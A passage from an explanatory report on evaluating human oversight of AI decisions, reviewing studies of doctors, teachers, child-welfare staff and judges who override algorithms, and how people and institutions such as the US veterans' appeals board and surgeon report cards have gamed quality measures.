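|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High to set up, then low for each error tested | High, because most rechecked cases contain no AI error | Low for measurement, since the organisation must handle appeals anyway |
| **Main bias** | Usually flatters the reviewer, because planted errors are easier or more frequent than real ones | Errors that both people miss count as correct decisions | Covers only decisions that someone chose to contest |
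| **Delay** | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks | Often weeks or months |

The AI's error rate largely determines whether repeat review is practical. At an error rate of 10%, 500 rechecked cases contain about 50 errors, enough to roughly estimate the reviewer's detection rate without planting any. At 0.1%, an organisation would have to recheck 200,000 cases to find 200 errors, so planting errors is the only realistic way to estimate how many the reviewer catches. The organisation should treat the detection rate for planted errors as an upper estimate, and check whether the planted errors resembled any real errors it later finds.

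## Comparing decisions made with and without a human reviewer

Planted errors and repeat reviews measure what share of the AI's mistakes a reviewer catches. But someone deciding whether to have a reviewer at all needs to know whether review makes the decisions better, worse or no different overall.

Before-and-after figures cannot show whether reviewers improve decisions, because other changes over the same period could produce the same figures. Suppose a lender hires reviewers in March, and wrong decisions fall from 5% to 4% by June. The reviewers may have caused the fall, but the supplier may also have updated the AI in April, or the spring applicants may have been easier to assess.

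The AI's log is a better starting point. If the AI decides first and the software records its decision, the lender knows what each decision would have been without a reviewer. The reviewed and unreviewed decisions differ only where the reviewer overrode the AI, so it is enough to find out whether the overrides were right. (This leaves out any deterrent effect on the supplier.)

### Outcomes that nobody sees

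Suppose the lender's reviewers override 60 decisions. They approve 20 loans that the AI refused, and 15 of those borrowers repay. They refuse the other 40 loans, which the AI had approved, so nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

If repayment is the test of a good decision, the reviewers corrected 15 errors and added five with their 20 approvals, leaving ten fewer errors. Their 40 refusals could all have been right or all wrong, so their total effect lies anywhere between 50 fewer wrong decisions and 30 more.

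This problem of missing outcomes arises whenever a decision prevents the event that would have shown whether the decision was right. An employer doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a judge doesn't see whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Laboratory trials avoid the problem by using cases with known answers, but field studies need another solution.

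### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI's recommendations.

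The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Psychologists call this second arrangement cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people resist bad advice.

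In the first block, only one of the AI's ten recommendations was wrong. Participants were right 81% of the time, nine percentage points less than the AI alone. They must therefore have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy was also their detection rate.

In the last three blocks, the doctors did better than the AI but worse than they would have without it, judging by the answers that half of them gave before seeing its recommendation. Those first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse.

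After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit from answering first. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

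The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The last block combined two faults, wrong recommendations and mismatched pictures, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A real fault would probably be less extreme, and doctors would usually see the patient as well as a recording.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes another experiment, in which people noticed errors far more often. At the end of a classification task, 93% of participants who had been warned about AI errors said they had detected some, compared with 82% of those who had not been warned. But a doctor using a failing system needs to notice that it makes more mistakes than it used to, which is harder than noticing that it makes some.

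### The same wrong grade under two labels

A reviewer might treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI. They also randomly chose whether it was too harsh (four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (one was right, so the fair grade was 2).

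| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| After review, grade too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| After review, grade too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers left 22% more of the error uncorrected if they believed the grade came from an AI, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When a grade was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no detectable difference. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it matters most to people whom an AI wrongly rejects or marks down.

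The label had a smaller effect than the review. Without a teacher, every grade would have been three points off. Teachers removed roughly half of that error when the grade was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient. This is a weak result because they could work out the fair grade by counting, though some teachers may have had their own views on how many points an answer deserved.

Goulas and colleagues link the deference to how capable and accountable teachers thought the grader was. They asked teachers about this only after the grading, so the link is suggestive at best. Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, and no real student was affected. Every suggested grade was wrong, so the trial cannot show how often teachers would have changed a correct one to a wrong one.

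University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a trial in a real economics course, where teaching assistants edited feedback suggested by AI. The 354 students in the trial revised their essays better with this feedback than with feedback written by people alone. The teaching assistants corrected 12% of the AI's judgments, which the university presents as a sign of how important oversight is. But the trial shows only that the AI improved the teaching assistants' feedback. It didn't test whether the teaching assistants improved the AI's feedback, because no students received that feedback unedited.

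### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call to help them decide which families to investigate. The software marked some of the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate one if a supervisor agreed.

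The county later discovered that the software had misread some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those staff should have seen, using data through December 2017. Researchers could not ethically have set up such an experiment, because it would have meant giving staff false information about children in danger.

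Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. Their corrections were clearer when the software had underestimated the score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After the investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had good reasons to depart from the score.

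De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this worked because staff had heard the call and could still look up the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. In a follow-up, Chouldechova (2022) calls such decisions "corrective overrides".

However, the study counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the same model would have produced with the right inputs. It is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for a technical fault, but it does not show that they can improve on the model when it works. For scores below the highest range, staff also showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

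The study also found that the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% before the score was introduced to 21% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of a change in policy or in the type of calls, so the score may well have helped. But this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the people who overrode it.

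### Judges who override a risk score

The most detailed evidence on overrides of a properly working algorithm comes from American bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where an algorithm estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court or be arrested again and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

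To compare a judge with the algorithm, the researchers needed to know what would have happened to defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. They used the fact that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random:

1. They took all the defendants with a risk score below some cutoff, whom the algorithm would release if it used that cutoff.
2. They compared judges who released different shares of this group, and extended the trend to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in it went free. For example, if judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those cases, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%, a straight line gives 16% at full release.
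3. They repeated this for many cutoffs, so that they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

The third step matters because a judge could reduce misconduct simply by detaining more people. When the release rates are equal, any remaining difference in misconduct reflects how well the judge or the algorithm identifies risky defendants.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

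The better judges were about as experienced as the others and overrode at similar rates, so neither seniority nor an override rate would identify them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

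These results depend on the extended trend being accurate and on judges aiming only to prevent misconduct. The researchers got similar results with several ways of extending the trend and several definitions of misconduct. By law, the judges may not pursue other aims in these decisions, so the assumption about their aims is more reasonable here than it would be in hiring or medicine.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The economist Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because they protected judges from blame if something went wrong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes from the wider literature that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The two findings are compatible,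 since marginal cases are only part of a judge's work.

#### A trial that cancels the missing outcomes

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) addresses the same problem with a randomised trial, in which the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation only in randomly selected cases. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows why randomising helps.

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
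|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 580 |
| Released, misconduct | 140 | 120 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 300 |

Because defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, about the same number in each would have behaved well if released. With the recommendation, the judge released 20 more of these defendants and so needlessly detained 20 fewer. The judge also released 20 fewer defendants who then committed misconduct. In total, the judge made 40 fewer wrong decisions with the recommendation, even though nobody knows how many of the 300 detentions in each group were mistaken.

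In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. The apparent conflict with Angelova and colleagues' findings may arise because the trial evaluated a single judge, who could resemble the 10% of judges in the other city. The language model's result also dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current models.

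The same design could test reviewers directly. A lender could let the AI decide alone in a random share of cases and compare the results with reviewed cases. When the stakes are high, the law often requires a person to decide, which rules this out. This is one reason so many trials randomise the AI's advice instead of the reviewer.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the AI helps only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer working alone in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in about 18.5% of cases, and the AI is right in 77% of those disagreements. A reviewer who overrides the AI whenever they disagree lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%.

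This reviewer can still be useful if they know something the AI does not. Suppose that in 40 of every 1,000 cases, the reviewer has a document that the AI never received. The AI gets 16 of those 40 right, and the reviewer gets 36. In the other 960 cases, the AI is right in 934 and the reviewer, working alone, is right in 816.

| What the reviewer does | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 |
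| Overrides at every disagreement | 852 |
| Overrides only on the strength of the document | 970 |

The extra document leads to 20 more correct decisions, but this gain disappears if the reviewer also overrides 21 of the other 960 cases at random.

Experiments mostly fit this reasoning. The standard review is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Schlicker and colleagues cite it for two patterns they also found in their own trial: people can make a very reliable AI less accurate, and an unreliable AI can make people perform worse than they would alone. In *Better Together?* (2025), the economists Grimon and Mills write that the meta-analysis also suggests people and an algorithm together are more likely to outperform either alone when the people know more about the task than the algorithm does and know where their advantage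 lies.

Even specialists find it hard to know when to defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The two are not independent when both are based on the same scan, because a blurred patch that misleads the AI may also mislead the radiologist. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% afterwards.

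#### Where people still add accuracy

The most encouraging recent result comes from Grimon and Mills's trial of 4,681 children reported to a child-protection agency in Colorado. For 17 months, a team of about five social workers could see an algorithm's risk score only for randomly selected families. The researchers then checked the children's hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigated.

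Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following the score. They were better at choosing which high-scoring children not to investigate. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could, though this difference is borderline statistically significant.

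The algorithm's score used families' past contact with the agency but not the new allegation, which the social workers had just heard read aloud. Notes of the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about what had changed in a family. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases.

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it would have done. They assumed it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the real outcome when the algorithm would have agreed with the workers. If only the workers investigated a child, Grimon and Mills assumed the child would have been just as well off without the investigation. If only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

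Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation". The assumptions favour the algorithm, so the teams' narrow lead is more impressive than it looks, but it comes from a calculation rather than a trial.

The workers' advantage may also not last. The tool was a simple statistical model that had no access to the text of the allegation, partly because the agency did not upload it to the state's servers. A modern AI could read the allegation and the family's history, so the workers would need some other source of information to add anything.

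Human reviewers therefore seem most likely to improve accuracy when they have relevant facts that the AI lacks, as in Colorado, or when the AI has broken down, as in Allegheny County and the heart-sound trial. Before hiring reviewers, an organisation can check for the first condition by listing the relevant information they will have that the AI will not. If there is nothing to list, reviewers have to interpret the same evidence better than the AI does, and the bail study suggests that few people can.

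### From an afternoon to years of routine work

A short trial can show that people fail to catch errors even under good conditions. The Greek teachers had one exercise to check and a list of which answers were right. If they left half of the error in place, a tired teacher with 30 exercises and no list will probably do no better.

Short trials are less reliable as estimates of how many errors a reviewer catches in practice. In the heart-sound trial, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. An AI in clinical use might be wrong once in a hundred cases, and the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of the errors if they were that rare. On the other hand, the participants had never used the system before and knew only the patients' age group and sex. A doctor with months of experience might recognise a fault sooner, or might have stopped looking for one, and a trial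 of forty recordings is too short to show which.

Skills can also change over time. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that doctors lose skills after working with AI. In Allegheny County, the staff who compensated for the faulty scores had years of practice without a scoring tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after such a tool is introduced would do as well, which a 17-month study could not show.

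The field studies cover longer periods, up to three and a half years in the study of judges, but the algorithms in them were simple scores that changed little. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people behave at work than of how well people can check a current AI, which writes fluent explanations and may change several times a year.

An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by repeating a small comparison on its own cases. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as Schemmer and colleagues did in their hotel-review experiment. If a hospital did this every few months for a random sample of scans with reference answers, the first decisions would show whether its doctors were losing skill, and comparing the final decisions with the AI's results would show whether the doctors were still improving on the AI.

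## How outcome measures are gamed

Rewarding reviewers for correcting errors is the obvious alternative if speed targets draw them away from that work, but people can game this measure too. Public bodies have published outcomes and rewarded good ones for decades, and people have gamed those measures, often by changing what counts as an error or which cases are included.

### Veterans' appeals and the 94% accuracy rate

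The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits, usually for a disability. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. Since 1998 the Board has had lawyers check a sample of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers find a legal error, they write to the judge, who can correct it before the decision goes out. The Board reports the share of drafts without errors as its accuracy rate. For more than a decade it told Congress that this rate was between 91% and 95%.

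*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the checks worked, using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board had picked 5–10% of drafts for checking at random, so the checked and unchecked drafts were, on average, equally difficult and came from the same judges. Any later difference between them would therefore be due to the check. If the lawyers' corrections helped, veterans should have appealed fewer of the checked decisions, and the court should have sent fewer of them back. The study found no appreciable difference in either.

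A rough calculation suggests that even a modest benefit would have been detectable. The lawyers reported errors in about 6% of drafts. If correcting those errors had satisfied the court, the share of appealed decisions that it sent back could have fallen by about six percentage points. Veterans appealed a tenth of all decisions around 2000. If they appealed checked decisions at the same rate, at least 3,000 of those reached the court, which is enough to distinguish a six-point gap from chance.

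SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, says the lawyers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as error-free, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the rate for all decisions may be different. But their choices can't explain why the lawyers found defective reasoning so much less often, because the lawyers and the court reviewed the same decisions.

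The Board has a partial defence, set out in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The court rarely reverses a decision outright. It usually sends the decision back because the explanation is inadequate, a standard the Board considers subjective, and often both sides agree to this without a judge examining the case. Many of the returned decisions may therefore have reached the right result. However, the Board's lawyers were supposed to check the explanations too, and court officials say such agreements generally acknowledge a mistake or a need for more information.

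### How the definition kept the score high

In the early years, a draft failed the check if it had a flaw in any of six areas, including format, which covered grammar and spelling. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), format flaws made up 38% of recorded flaws, and leaving them out would have raised the 2001 accuracy rate from 87% to 92%. GAO recommended counting only errors likely to make the court reverse a decision or send it back, and the Board agreed. The advice was reasonable because a count dominated by spelling mistakes can hide serious errors, so narrowing a definition is not always gaming.

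The lawyers found far fewer errors than the court did, even though the new standard was meant to predict what the court would do. By 2023 they looked only for "undebatable" errors, and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree before they could report one to the judge. The Board reported 91.9% accuracy in 2022 for cases under its new appeals procedure, but from 2019 to 2022 the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

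Ho and colleagues conclude that the checks probably failed by design, because correcting errors conflicted with meeting the accuracy target. Every error the lawyers recorded lowered the accuracy figure the Board showed to Congress. David Ames, who ran the checks and later co-wrote the study, says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

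The score also did not reflect the pressure on judges. In 2018 the Board decided 62% more cases than the year before and still reported 94% accuracy. One judge told the researchers about having to sign decisions they would never have signed in earlier years.

### Colleagues who check each other

The same government department also has specialists review samples of work by the staff who make the first decision on a veteran's claim. Other specialists check those reviews, and in the summer of 2018 the average score was 99%. The department's inspector general re-examined 180 of the reviews for *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (VA OIG, 2020) and found that 63 (35%) had missed at least one error. One veteran was owed over $70,000 as a result. The head of the programme suggested that specialists might be overlooking colleagues' mistakes to protect one another.

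The rules made leniency easier. A second specialist checked a review only if the first had reported an error, mainly to confirm that the error was real. Staff could also ask managers at their own office to cancel an error that counted against them. The inspector general examined 60 cancelled findings and judged that managers should have upheld half of them. The department replied that its own later check of 224 reviews had found 91.1% accurate.

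### Surgeons who turn patients away

Surgeons can improve their results by choosing healthier patients. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass operations in December 1990. In 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing both. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that these "report cards" had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Among cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

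A hospital can lower its published death rate for surgery by refusing to operate on sicker patients, even if more people die as a result. Suppose an invented hospital sees 800 healthier and 200 sicker patients. With surgery, 1% of the healthier and 10% of the sicker patients die. Without it, 20% of the sicker patients die. If the hospital operates on everyone, 28 patients die and its published rate is 2.8%. If it operates only on the healthier patients, the published rate falls to 1%, but 48 patients die in total because 40 of the sicker patients die without surgery.

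| | Operate on everyone | Turn away the sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 28 of 1,000 | 8 of 800 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 28 | 48 |

To avoid being misled in this way, Dranove and colleagues followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. Most people with a heart attack go straight to the nearest hospital, so surgeons' preferences could hardly affect who was in the group. The researchers compared trends in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards appeared, hospitals performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals also gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

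The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals, and earlier studies found large improvements in New York's bypass care. Some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated ones attracted more patients. The earlier studies looked only at patients who had surgery, so some of the improvement may have come from turning others away. But the less favourable conclusion of Dranove and colleagues covers only the first few years, and it assumes that nothing else changed heart care in the two states at the time.

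### Death rates and palliative care

English hospitals could improve a published death rate, without any change in deaths, by recording more patients as receiving palliative care, which is care for people who are seriously ill or dying. The Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio divides a hospital's actual deaths by the number expected for patients like its own, and multiplies the result by 100. Recording more patients as palliative raises the expected number, which lowers the ratio.

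Suppose a hospital has 500 deaths when 450 were expected, which gives a ratio of 111, where 100 is average. If new palliative care codes raise the expected number to 510, the ratio falls to 98, although the same 500 people died. More codes may also mean that the hospital has started to record its palliative care properly, so an increase is a reason to check patients' notes, not proof of gaming.

England's later official indicator does not adjust for palliative care. This removes the incentive, but it makes hospitals that look after many dying patients appear worse. Publishing death rates has also helped expose bad care. High rates among emergency patients led inspectors to investigate Stafford Hospital in 2008, and they found serious failings.

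### What reviewers of AI might do

An organisation that rewards its reviewers for correcting AI errors could face similar problems. The table's middle column contains inferences from other fields, not documented cases of AI oversight.

| Form of gaming | How it might look in AI review | Related evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing what counts as an error | The organisation scores only errors that nobody could dispute | The Board's lawyers reported only "undebatable" errors |
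| Sending hard cases elsewhere | A radiologist refers difficult scans to a colleague, and they drop out of the radiologist's score | Surgeons accepted healthier patients |
| Correcting trivial matters | A reviewer fixes the spelling in AI-written reports and claims each fix as an error removed | Format flaws were 38% of those recorded at the Board |
| Choosing lenient second reviewers | Two recruiters recheck each other's cases and find nothing wrong | Claims specialists scored 99% but missed errors in 35% of reviews |
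| Learning to spot tests | Reviewers tell each other what the planted errors look like | Airport screeners may have learned to recognise stored images |
| Discouraging appeals | The organisation makes the appeal form hard to find, so fewer decisions get overturned | Detention affects whether immigrants appeal, however flawed the decision |

The last piece of evidence comes from *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US agency that advises on administrative procedure.

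Fixing some of these problems can create others. If every error counts equally, reviewers have a reason to hunt for trivial ones. Counting only serious errors removes that incentive, but somebody then has to decide which errors are serious. Similarly, a panel that can set aside disputed cases can use that power to raise a reviewer's score. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 30 of the AI's 50 errors, or 60%. If a friendly panel marks 15 of the 20 missed errors as disputed, the rate rises to 30 out of 35, or 86%. The panel should therefore decide which cases are disputed before it sees the reviewer's answers.

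### Chance and case difficulty

Even scores that nobody has gamed can be unfair to individual reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers each detect 60% of AI errors in the long run. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n), where n is the number of errors in each reviewer's sample.

| AI errors per reviewer | Typical best score of the 20 | Typical worst score |
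|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 90% | about 30% |
| 100 | 69% | 51% |
| 400 | 65% | 55% |

With ten errors each, a manager would probably praise one reviewer and retrain another for no reason. A fairer estimate moves each score towards the team average, and moves it further when the score is less reliable:

estimated detection rate = team average + reliability × (own score − team average)

If reviewers' true rates of catching errors average 60% with a standard deviation of five points, the reliability of their scores is about 0.09 when they are tested on ten errors and 0.51 when they are tested on 100. A score of 90% then suggests a true rate of only about 63% on the ten-error test and about 75% on the 100-error test.

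In 2022 the Board's lawyers checked 1,779 drafts under the new procedure and found errors in 144. That is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points by the Board's standard. But it is far too few to rank individual judges. With 90 judges, roughly the number the Board had a few years earlier, there would be about 20 drafts and fewer than two errors for each.

Differences in case difficulty can make scores misleading even when samples are large. In the next example, reviewer B is better at catching both easy and hard errors but has a lower overall score because B's cases are harder.

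| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70% |
| Reviewer B | 34 of 40 (85%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 55% |

If both had faced equal numbers of easy and hard errors, A would have scored 55% and B 60%. But this adjustment works only if the records show which cases are hard. Dranove and colleagues note that doctors usually know more about their patients than any database does, so they can choose patients who are healthier than their records indicate. Reviewers might likewise choose cases that are easier than they appear in the records. If reviewers can label their own cases as difficult, they can also raise their adjusted scores through labeling, much as a hospital could through how it codes patients.

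When a surgeon is ranked on a small number of cases, a few unlucky deaths can put them at the bottom. Results vary more for very sick patients, so a cautious surgeon may avoid such patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average.

Assigning cases at random is a better solution where any reviewer can handle any case, because reviewers can't choose the easy ones and the difficulty of their caseloads evens out over time. It doesn't suit cases that need a particular specialist, such as a child's heart scan.

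Some gaps are too large for either explanation. Ho, Marcus and Ray mention two disability judges who worked in the same office and heard claims from the same population. One granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. At least one of them was probably making many mistakes, but the percentages cannot show which.

### Defences and the evidence for them

The evidence most directly supports having outsiders score the cases, since the court and the inspector general both found many errors that insiders had missed. But outsiders may know less about the work, and Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that staff may ignore feedback from people they don't respect. Bevan and Hood add that the bodies meant to guard against gaming of England's targets mostly had limited independence.

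Outsiders also need to handle disputes about the scores. By the time of the inspector general's study, specialists no longer reviewed staff at their own office, but managers there could still cancel the findings. Even an honest outside score does not by itself improve decisions. Around 2000, the court sent back or reversed about two-thirds of the appealed decisions it ruled on, and the share was no lower two decades later.

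If reviewers can't predict which cases will be sampled, they can't save their effort for those cases. Random sampling doesn't prevent lenient scoring, as the Board's high accuracy rate shows, but it did allow researchers to discover that the checks had no effect. The sample must also be drawn from all cases. GAO found that a national check on veterans' claims included too few claims that had moved between offices. Those claims had historically contained more errors, so the reported accuracy may have been too high. If reviewers can refer cases to each other, the organisation should sample the referred cases too.

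Using several measures makes some gaming easier to detect. The Board's accuracy rate looked convincing until researchers compared it with what the court did. Measuring everyone who might have needed surgery revealed harm that the death rate after surgery did not show. An organisation could do the same by counting errors in all cases that enter the queue, including those a reviewer passes on. But more measures do not remove the incentive to game. Bevan and Hood cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's work as showing that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent significant distortion.

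People have less reason to hide errors when results are used to learn instead of to punish. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that the Social Security Administration used reviews to trace some persistent errors to ambiguous policies, and that clarifying the policies made decisions more consistent and accurate. One of the three was a senior official in the agency's appeals office, so this is partly an insider's account.

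Learning also requires someone to act on the findings. The Board's judges were free to ignore the lawyers' memos, and in 2023 GAO found that nobody tracked whether they corrected the errors. GAO reported in June 2024 that the Board had since begun requiring judges to say in writing whether they agree and are addressing the error. The staff who decided veterans' first claims got no credit towards their work quotas for correcting their own mistakes, and the inspector general estimated that 18% of the errors they had accepted were never corrected.

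Keeping scores private may also weaken the pressure to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post about research on report cards, concludes that both better care and patient selection appear only when the results are public. If AI review works the same way, an organisation that wants the full benefit of publishing scores should expect some gaming too. It could reduce individuals' temptation to game their scores by publishing only the team's score and giving reviewers their own results in private, though none of these studies tested this.

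## Combining speed, availability and correction in one set of measures

A correction that comes after the harm is worth little to the person harmed, so speed has to stay in any set of measures for human oversight. Speed and correction fit together in a chain:

share of AI errors corrected in time = share reached in time × share detected × share put right

A reviewer reaches an error in time by finishing the case while a correction would still help. The share detected counts only errors reached in time, and the share put right counts only those detected. Availability affects the first share, because nobody reaches a case when no reviewer is on duty. Here are two invented teams:

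| | Reached in time | Detected | Put right | Corrected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast team | 99% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Thorough team | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

A dashboard of response times would make the fast team look better, but that team has almost nothing to gain from more speed. Reaching every error in time would add less than half a percentage point to its result, while raising detection from 50% to 60% would add nine points. If it slowed down and reached only 90% of errors in time, it would need a detection rate of 55% to match its current result.

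A service level can't replace the first share, because it covers all the cases in the queue. Hard cases take longer and probably contain more errors, and some errors never enter the queue. The chain also leaves out correct decisions, so it needs to be reported with the false override rate.

### A waiting car and a refused benefit

Imagine a driverless car that waits up to 20 seconds for an agent's answer and, if none arrives, acts on its own best guess. The AI errors are the cases where that guess would be wrong. If the fast team could match the thorough team's figures by looking at the scene for a few seconds longer, the cars would make fewer mistakes. But if agents took so long that only 20% of answers arrived within the limit, only 17% of errors would be corrected in time, even with a detection rate of 95%.

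How long a car can safely wait for an answer depends on where it is. An empty car facing a stopped school bus can wait a minute and do little harm, but a car on a railway crossing can't. A company should therefore set different response-time limits for different situations. It can also make some questions less urgent by programming the car to stay where it is until someone answers.

A benefit refusal allows more time for review, but not unlimited time. Suppose one office reviews refusals after a week and detects 50% of the wrong ones, while another takes four weeks and detects 80%. Both correct 90% of the errors they detect. If the harm comes all at once after six weeks, when the claimant faces eviction, both offices act in time, and the slower one corrects 72% of wrong refusals while the faster one corrects 45%.

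If the harm builds up evenly over ten weeks without money, the first share should be the part of the harm that a correction can still prevent. That is 90% after one week and 60% after four:

quick office: 90% × 50% × 90% ≈ 41%

slow office: 60% × 80% × 90% ≈ 43%

The slow office is now barely ahead, and with one more week of delay it would fall behind, at 36%.

Both calculations assume that a person reviews every refusal. If reviewers see only contested refusals, and 20% of wrongly refused claimants contest the decision, the slow office can correct at most 14.4% of the errors (20% × 80% × 90%), even if it answers every appeal on time.

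### What organisations assume instead of measuring

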